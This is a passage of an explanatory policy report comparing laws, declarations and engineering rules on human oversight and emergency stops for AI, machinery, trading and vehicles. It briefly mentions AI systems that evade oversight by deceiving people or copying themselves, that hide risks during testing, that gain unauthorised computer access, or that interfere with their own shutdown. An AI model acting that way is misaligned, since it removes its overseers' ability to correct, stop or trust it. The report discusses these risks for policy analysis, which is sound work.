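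The newest rules concern AI services that imitate people, such as companion chatbots. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026 and that they took effect on 15 July. Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit the service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This gives users control over only their own conversation, but it is useful if a chatbot is designed to keep lonely people talking.

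The draft of these measures would have required providers to assess users for signs of distress and respond in tiers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Providers could have sent a prepared supportive reply if the user's life, health or property seemed at risk, but a human operator would have had to take over the conversation if the user expressed an intention to commit suicide or self-harm.

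This use of a human differs from any in the EU's laws because the operator replaces the system instead of checking its work. The operator takes over when the user should not be talking to a machine, which is close to the dignity rationale for oversight. The arrangement would still depend on software, since nobody takes over until the chatbot has recognised the danger, and a user who only hints at suicide may never reach a person. A provider with millions of users would also need trained staff on call at all hours.

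Latham & Watkins also describe a Chinese rule from March 2026 that requires human control of AI projects. Organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up ethics committees to review it. Experts must also review some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

### Appeal afterwards: Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on high-risk AI in the United States, but it never took effect. It would have let people appeal harmful decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told reporters that the original had been "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026, *Colorado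 governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies whenever a tool's output "materially influences" the decision, even if an employee makes the final choice. A bank therefore can't avoid the law by having a loan officer sign the refusals, though that might work under Article 22 of the GDPR.

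After an adverse outcome, the business has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review". The act defines this more precisely than the EU's laws do. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
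- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limits and inputs, and the main factors behind the output.

Two items on this list concern what the reviewer does, while Article 14 of the EU's act lists only what overseers must be able to do. If the woman whose credit score suffered from a previous tenant's phone bill lived in Denver, her reviewer would have to read the phone company's letter because it is primary evidence. The business must also keep records of its compliance for three years, so the state attorney general could ask what the reviewer had read.

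However, the business has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado General Assembly's own summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, omits this qualifier and simply describes a right to request review. A bank could perhaps argue that half an hour of a loan officer's time costs more than it would earn from a €500 loan, and if that argument succeeds, people with small claims lose the protection. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, which may settle how much cost justifies refusing a review. The right to correction doesn't cover scores or predictions, so the woman could have the bill removed from her data, but the act would not require anyone to correct her score.

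### Brazil's missing person

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have "a natural person" review decisions made solely by automated processing. The government removed those words before the law took effect, and when Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. People can still request a review, but the law does not stop a company from using another program to do it.

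Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would restore human involvement in automated decisions. As introduced, it copied most of the list of human oversight measures in Article 14 of the proposed EU AI Act, including awareness of automation bias and the powers to disregard an output and interrupt the system. It also gave people affected by AI a right to human intervention in some decisions. FIEMG (2025), an industry federation from the state of Minas Gerais, praised the bill for recognizing the need for effective human supervision, so this part seems less controversial among businesses than expected.

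The Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house in March 2025. A special committee there held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In late May 2026 the bill was still waiting for a vote in the lower house, along with a government bill to create a national AI regulation system, according to the business newspaper Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026).

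### A human decision first: firing and medical care

California's "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer relies "primarily" on a system's output, a human must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other information such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. The employer may not use an output for the decision if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026).

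*California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example in which software analyses timecards and flags an employee for chronic absenteeism. A manager looks at her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag against her. The law's alternative, checking the output against the data that produced it, would not have caught the error, because the timecards would show the same absences.

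SB 947 doesn't define what it means to rely "primarily" on an automated system, so an employer might claim that a productivity score was only one of several factors. But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible, since the employee can't know what her manager looked at. The $500 penalty per violation is low enough that many large employers could ignore it, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

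The law is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. He called that bill "overly broad" and thought forthcoming privacy regulations would partly duplicate it (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The new bill also began with wider coverage, but amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and deleted "deactivation", the platforms' word for closing a driver's account (CalMatters, 2026, *SB 947*). California generally treats ride-hailing drivers as contractors, so drivers like the Uber drivers who won in Amsterdam are mostly not covered. Unionised employees can also lose the protection if their collective agreement clearly waives it and contains its own safeguards against algorithmic discrimination.

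Health insurance laws are stricter about who the human must be. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary, and software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Arizona has required a medical professional to review such denials individually since July 2026. A 2025 Texas law forbids companies that review claims from using automated systems to make these denials, even "partly". In 2026, California added a rule for treatment itself, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

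These insurance laws generally let software approve a claim but not refuse one on its own. The European Commission suggested the same rule for bank loans in the early 1990s, and it greatly reduces the number of cases that people must review. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a day and its software would refuse 5% of them. Clinicians would need about 83 hours to spend ten minutes on each of those 500 cases, the same time reviewers would need to spend 30 seconds on each of the 10,000. The clinicians would miss every wrongly approved claim, but those errors cost the insurer money and rarely hurt the patient. However, a law can more easily require a doctor to make the decision than require the doctor to spend ten minutes on it.

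### Rules for US federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 applies stricter requirements to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or otherwise significant effects on people. Agencies must test such a system before use and monitor it afterwards, train its operators, and ensure suitable human oversight and intervention. Where practicable, the system needs a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

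The memorandum requires both human supervision and an appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices and, unlike most of the other laws, the memorandum requires them to stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, national security systems are exempt, and a citizen can't sue an agency simply for ignoring the memorandum. The 2025 memorandum replaced a Biden administration version and dropped its instruction to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human, where practicable.

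### The main laws compared

The table shows where each law stood at the latest date for which its status is clear.

| Law | Status | Who is bound | Which systems | What the human must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Companies that provide AI, or products and services using it | High-impact AI | Manage and supervise the system |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | In force since 1 March 2026 | Organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI | All AI in principle, with stricter rules for high-risk systems | Keep control and intervene in decisions |
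| China, measures on human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | Providers of these services | Companion chatbots and similar services | Exit easily, as a user |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Proposed; before the lower house in May 2026 | Those who develop, supply or use AI | Mainly high-risk AI | Supervise the system and review decisions |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Signed; due on 1 January 2027 | Developers, and businesses that use the tools | Tools that materially influence decisions in seven areas | Reconsider an adverse decision and change it |
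| California, SB 947 | Signed; due on 1 July 2027 | Employers | Tools used to discipline or fire employees | Corroborate the output before using it |
| California, SB 1120 | In force since 1 January 2025 | Health insurers and plans | Tools that assess medical necessity | Decide on every denial, as a clinician |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Issued in April 2025 | Federal agencies | High-impact AI | Oversee, intervene and hear appeals |

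Lawmakers seem to require a human decision only where decisions are few and serious. An employer fires far fewer people than it turns down for jobs, so SB 947 can require a person's involvement in every dismissal at modest cost. The vetoed bill's wider coverage would have cost much more. A right to appeal suits large numbers of decisions because most people don't use it.

These laws would protect the woman whose career break the CV tool misread to very different degrees. In South Korea, the tool's vendor would have to provide some form of supervision, but the supermarket chain that rejected her probably would not. In California, SB 947 would not help her because she was never an employee. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will give people some rights to opt out of automated decisions or appeal them, with exceptions for certain hiring tools. Colorado would protect her most,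 since the chain would have to tell her about the tool's role and offer her a review by someone who looks at her actual CV. But if a few hundred other applicants whose CVs no one had read also asked for a review, the chain could argue that reviewing them all was not commercially reasonable.

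## What have states and companies promised about human control?

The only binding international treaty on AI is not yet in force, and its article on oversight does not use the word "human". States have been more explicit about human control in summit declarations, UN resolutions and leaders' statements, none of which are binding. In 2024 companies went further than states and promised not to build or release models whose risks they could not contain.

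### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Article 8 obliges each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". When the Council announced the treaty, its example of such a requirement was identifying AI-generated content, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. A state could probably comply by having an agency audit AI systems, without giving anyone the power to overrule or stop one.

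Two later articles come closer to requiring human control. Article 15 requires effective safeguards, which could include review by a person, for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. Article 16 requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but does not require it to impose one.

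The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's principles or take other appropriate measures. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the treaty, Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would implement the principles through the AI Act. The treaty therefore creates no obvious new oversight duty for a bank in the EU. It excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security.

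As of late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. The treaty takes effect at least three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from countries that are. No EU country has signed separately, so, among the present signatories, those three would have to come from a group of 15 that includes Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Until a signatory ratifies, international law requires only that it not defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that obligation by announcing that it won't join.

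### Summit declarations and UN resolutions

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, listed "appropriate human oversight" among many matters that need attention, but did not explain what would make oversight appropriate. They were more specific about the danger, warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

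The strongest wording came six months later in Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from a model able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers were considering a system that might not stop when told to, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act mostly assumes that a system will stop if a competent person tells it to. They also planned to work on shared risk thresholds before the next summit. China did not sign the statement.

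That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for safe and trustworthy AI, but it contained nothing comparable on human oversight or loss of control. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government complained that the statement did not adequately address national security. The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 dealt mainly with sharing AI's benefits, with trustworthy AI as one of several themes.

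Governments may still be worried about control despite this change. The Bletchley summit was about safety, while the organisers of the Paris and New Delhi summits invited more countries and broadened the agenda to include jobs, energy and access to computing. For a country with few data centres, losing control of a frontier model is at first a problem for other countries. Still, the Seoul statement offers more international backing for a shutdown rule than anything the later summits produced.

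The wording at the United Nations moved slightly the other way. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-proposed resolution encouraging states to promote human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions. Such review resembles the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR, but the resolution only recommends it. A Chinese-led resolution that July focused on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and listed "robust human oversight" among the subjects for discussion. None of these resolutions covers military AI.

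### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and a few more joined later. Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

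Suppose a developer's threshold is the ability to substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer finds in testing that a new model can do this, so it adds filters that block dangerous questions. If outside testers keep getting past the filters, the developer has to keep the model off the market. If it also can't protect the model from theft, it should arguably stop developing it, because a thief could use the model without the filters.

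The developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the mitigations are good enough. No outside body can rule that the developer has broken its commitment. The commitment also depends on the developer noticing the problem in time, which would be hardest with a model that has already evaded oversight during testing.

About a dozen companies have published frameworks, some after the deadline, the Paris summit. Several have made their promises depend on what rivals do. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

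The argument for this change is that a pause by one careful company accomplishes little if less careful ones continue, and may let them take the lead. But a company with a large lead can pause at little risk even without a promise. The promise matters most when two companies are about equally advanced, which is when it lapses under the new policy. The Seoul commitments were supposed to ease this problem because all the signatories made the same promise at once. But the commitments gave companies no way to check whether the others were keeping it, so each had to decide for itself whether to trust its competitors.

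### "Meaningful human control" of weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It added "meaningful" because even a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him is literally in control. The group wanted the person to have enough information about the target and the surroundings, to be able to act in time, and to be responsible for the result.

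Many states have adopted the phrase, but the United States prefers the wording of its Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials argue that a weapon can carry out a commander's intention without anyone controlling it by hand. A missile that homes in on a tank may hit it more reliably than one steered by a soldier who is afraid. They think "control" suggests a degree of manual involvement that would make some weapons less accurate.

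Critics reply that a commander could exercise judgment once, at launch, and leave everything else to the machine. That seems acceptable for a missile that flies for thirty seconds towards a known tank, but not for a drone that spends two days searching a province for anything that looks like a tank. Both sides accept the missile, so much of their disagreement is about how long a single human decision remains valid and how wide an area it can cover.

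In 2018 China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that have several characteristics at once, including that nobody can terminate them after they start. Such a ban would not cover a weapon with a working stop function, even if no one had chosen its targets.

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on non-binding principles for autonomous weapons, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them. The chair's later draft combined the competing phrases "human judgement" and "human control" into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The talks require consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, but the United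 States opposed a similar resolution a year later. The mandate of the expert group drafting elements of a possible agreement expires at the end of 2026.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that this was the first such agreement between the two countries and followed months of resistance. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post still described it as an "understanding" that the two sides might discuss in more detail.

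The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review was broader, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The information matters because a leader might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If software produced the warning and there is no time to check it, the leader still makes the decision but has to rely on a warning that nobody has verified. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to think that senior officials are less prone to it.

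### The US-China dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to a broader AI dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, which appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

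Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

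The most specific result is oral. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He worded it differently later in the interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

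These are very different promises. Taken literally, the first would require a person to take part every time a ship's defences shot down a missile, which the Pentagon's directive does not. A general could keep the second by ordering an offensive and letting software pick every target. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so nobody can look up which version the presidents meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

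The incident channel could be more useful because it needs less trust. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules that make companies report serious incidents to them, and then a shared threshold for alerting each other. The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a reporting duty in the United States, but it would give companies 15 days to report, which is much too slow for an attack in progress.

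### Do promises without legal force matter?

States can legally bind themselves through public statements. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests, because they were specific and France had intended to commit itself. Biden and Xi, by contrast, only "affirmed the need" for human control. Vladimir Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with another declaration, which he, Trump and Xi issued in Shenzhen on nuclear risks and other matters, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At the same round of meetings, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

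Defenders of declarations argue that these texts supply definitions and pressure for later laws, and some good examples support them. The EU took most of the AI Act's definition of an AI system from the OECD, and Article 14 followed the Commission's non-binding ethics guidelines. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of framework that companies promised in Seoul, though it does not require them to stop developing a model whose risks they can't contain.

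The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, still contains a promise to stop. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but signatories use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so the Commission can hold them to it. Anthropic, which rewrote its own policy, signed the code and can't change it.

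In each of these cases, a legislature or regulator already wanted a rule and needed wording for it. Twelve years of talks about meaningful human control have produced no treaty on autonomous weapons, because the states with the most advanced weapons do not want one. The defenders are right about domestic AI law, but the sceptics are right about military use, where nobody is ready to turn the presidents' phrases into rules.

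States that copy a text into law can copy its gaps as easily as its definitions. A state that copies Article 8 of the Council of Europe's convention word for word will have a law that requires oversight of AI systems but does not explicitly require a person to do it.

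## How do emergency stop rules work for machines, trading and vehicles?

Regulators have long required emergency stops on factory machines, and more recently wrote similar rules for trading software and driverless vehicles. These rules are more specific than the AI Act's requirement for a "stop" button because they specify what has to stop and what state it should end up in.

### Machinery

A manufacturer that sells a machine in the EU must normally fit it with an emergency stop. This duty comes from the 2006 Machinery Directive, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace on 20 January 2027. The new regulation also requires a normal stop, which brings the machine safely to rest and then cuts the energy to its moving parts. If the power must stay on for some work, such as adjusting a part, the machine may have an operational stop, and its control system must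 then check that the machine stays still.

A machine's emergency stop is for actual or impending danger. It must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it must work in every operating mode. Once the button is pressed, the stop command holds until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Otherwise, someone resetting the button could start a press while a colleague's hand was still inside. If a conveyor belt feeds a packing robot, the belt's emergency stop must also halt the robot if letting it continue would be dangerous.

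Hand-held tools don't need an emergency stop, and neither do machines where one wouldn't reduce the risk, for instance because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time. Unlike the exception the European Parliament once proposed for AI systems, this second exception depends only on risk, so a manufacturer can't leave out the button because stopping would spoil the product.

The international standard for emergency stops on machines is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually known as ISO 13850. Designers use it to decide where to put the buttons, how much of a plant each one stops (its "span of control") and how the machine should stop, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *Safety of machinery*. The sensor manufacturer Leuze explains that the button must be red on a yellow background, so that people recognise it without thinking, and must stop the entire machine unless doing so would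 cause hazards.

Engineers sort stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once, and the machine comes to rest by itself.
- Category 1 keeps the power on to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop leaves the machine powered, so it could move if its controls fail. That risk is acceptable between two steps of a job but not when someone is trapped.

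Cutting the power immediately, as a category 0 stop does, can be dangerous. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design, gives the example of a cold mill, which rolls sheet metal under high tension. A sudden loss of power would leave the sheet under tension, and it might break. A category 1 stop lowers the tension gradually so that workers can handle the sheet safely. In a fire, however, the magazine recommends category 0 because people need to get out immediately.

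Other machines need power to brake or to hold a load. If a heavy saw blade takes a minute to coast to a halt but its motor can brake it in four seconds, cutting the power first leaves the worker next to a spinning blade for another 56 seconds. A crane that holds steel with an electromagnet would drop its load if it lost power. The EU regulation therefore requires that machines not drop any part they are holding if the power fails, and it lets some circuits stay connected during maintenance to hold parts in place.

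The manufacturer decides whether the machine should brake, lower its load or lose power in an emergency stop when it assesses the machine's risks before the sale. The worker who hits the button only has to recognise danger, and a false alarm usually stops production for a few minutes.

Machines that move on their own, such as warehouse robots, often have nobody close enough to press a stop button. The regulation requires a remote supervisory function where relevant. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see its working area, directly or through a camera. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active. A remote-controlled vehicle must stop automatically if it doesn't receive a validation signal within a specified time, so losing the connection stops it too.

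The regulation also covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Their control systems must not let them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The requirements that the Digital Omnibus moved into the regulation from the AI Act are due by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French body that follows workplace safety law, notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes into them. From January 2027, before those requirements are due, an AI system that controls a robot's brakes must meet the regulation's stopping rules.

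### Trading

The EU requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues, such as exchanges, it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm with one faulty algorithm might have to cancel all its orders.

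The power covers only unexecuted orders, which are offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. Cancelling them prevents future trades but doesn't undo past ones, so a firm that has already bought a billion euros' worth of unwanted shares still owns them. The regulation separately requires that firms be able to shut down a trading algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. For example, if a firm that accounts for much of the trading in a share suddenly stopped, the share's price could jump.

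The same regulation requires that compliance staff always have either direct access to the kill functionality or contact with the people who have it. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must assess its systems every year, and the assessment must include a stress test with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

The United States took a different approach with Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The rule relies mainly on automatic limits, which would stop a faulty program even if nobody noticed the fault. Brokers with direct market access must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above pre-set credit or capital limits. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

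Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its systems had no such limits. The rule had applied for about a year. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the markets. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated it.

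When 212 small customer orders arrived that morning, the old function kept sending orders to fill them because, after a change in 2005, it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute of this trading.

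Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool didn't display that limit, raised no automatic alerts and could not block orders. Knight already had the right technology in another part of the firm, where certain strategies shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

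The system stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the fault. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

An EU-style kill functionality, which cancels unexecuted orders, would probably have achieved little unless somebody also shut down Knight's router, because the router was creating new orders and filling them quickly. The staff could presumably have shut it down, but they treated the problem as a bug to fix. Knight's failure was mostly that nobody had decided beforehand how large an unexplained position had to be before someone stopped the router.

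Knight's annual reviews missed the weakness because they checked that existing controls worked as intended and never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by mistakenly trading on test data, the firm changed only the system responsible. Five months later, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied.

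### Vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157, which international vehicle regulators adopted in 2020, sets stopping rules for systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver's constant attention. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023.

When the system approaches a situation it can't handle, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. It must keep driving in the meantime and make its warnings more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

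At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking, so the system has to drive safely for about half a kilometre after it asks the driver to take over. After a severe failure, it may begin the stopping manoeuvre immediately. The rules originally required the car to stop in its own lane, which could cause a rear-end collision on a fast road. They now also let it change lanes during the manoeuvre, so it can stop on the hard shoulder.

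Because a driverless car has no driver, Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires the car's owner to appoint a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly, but must deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is needed. The AI Act places no such personal duty on human overseers.

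The German law also limits the supervisor's power over the car. If the supervisor approves a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must bring itself to a "minimal-risk condition", which means stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It must also stop in this way if it loses its radio connection or somebody gains unauthorised access to it. The supervisor can always deactivate the car.

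Since July 2026, a California law passed in 2024, AB 1777, has let emergency officials send driverless-car companies an electronic message marking an area their cars must avoid. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay out of the area. The law presumably requires this instead of a simple stop because stationary robotaxis could block a fire engine.

### What counts as a safe state

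A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system causes no further harm, and standing still isn't always enough to reach one. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over to get it out of traffic, dragging her about six metres. The software was programmed to reach a safe state by pulling over, which would have been sensible in most minor collisions.

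Stopping can also be safe for one car but not for a fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo robotaxis stopped at or near junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Dozens of stopped cars can block a district when ambulances need to get through, whereas one is only a nuisance.

Some systems cannot reach a safe state quickly. An airliner at cruising altitude has to keep flying until it can land, so its designers duplicate critical parts instead of relying on a stop. Trading is somewhere in between, because cancelling every order prevents new trades but leaves the firm with the risk of the shares it already holds. People who write stop rules therefore have to know what the system is doing when someone stops it and who depends on it.

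### What makes a stop testable

An inspector can press a machine's emergency stop, time the response, and fail the machine if the right parts don't halt in the required state. Such a test depends on five conditions: a defined object to stop, a known safe state, a person with authority to stop it, a specified response time and regular tests. The older rules for machines, trading and vehicles meet these conditions to different degrees.

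| | Machinery | Trading in the EU | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The machine, and linked equipment that would be dangerous | Any or all unexecuted orders | The car |
| Safe state | Dangerous movement has ended without creating a new hazard | No orders waiting, though past trades remain | Standing still with hazard lights on, in as safe a place as possible |
| Who can stop it | Anyone who can reach the button | Staff with access to the kill functionality | The driver, or Germany's technical supervisor |
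| Response time | As quickly as possible without new risks | Immediately, after alerts within five seconds | A stop if the driver doesn't respond to a ten-second warning |
| Tests | Assessment before sale, then inspections by employers | Yearly self-assessment and stress test | Approval tests, and regular checks in Germany |

The response times for machinery and trading are the least precise. "Immediately" sets no time limit that an inspector can check, although she can compare a machine's measured stopping time with the time its manufacturer assumed in the risk assessment. The condition about people also needs to do more than name who can order a stop. Any worker may press a machine's stop button because a needless stop costs little. Where stopping is expensive, as it was at Knight, staff tend to hesitate, so they also need a rule about when to use their authority.

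A hosted AI model, which customers reach only through servers its developer controls, can meet three of the conditions. The developer can authorize a duty manager to cut off access and write down the events that should trigger a cutoff. It can set a response time, such as 15 minutes from the decision until every server refuses requests, and measure whether it meets that limit. It can also run regular tests, for instance by cutting off one region or a small share of customers at a quiet hour. Companies would probably avoid a complete test because it would interrupt the service for everyone, but a factory can also check its emergency stop buttons without stopping every machine at once. No technical obstacle prevents legislators from requiring all this, though whether an advanced model could interfere with its own shutdown is a separate question.

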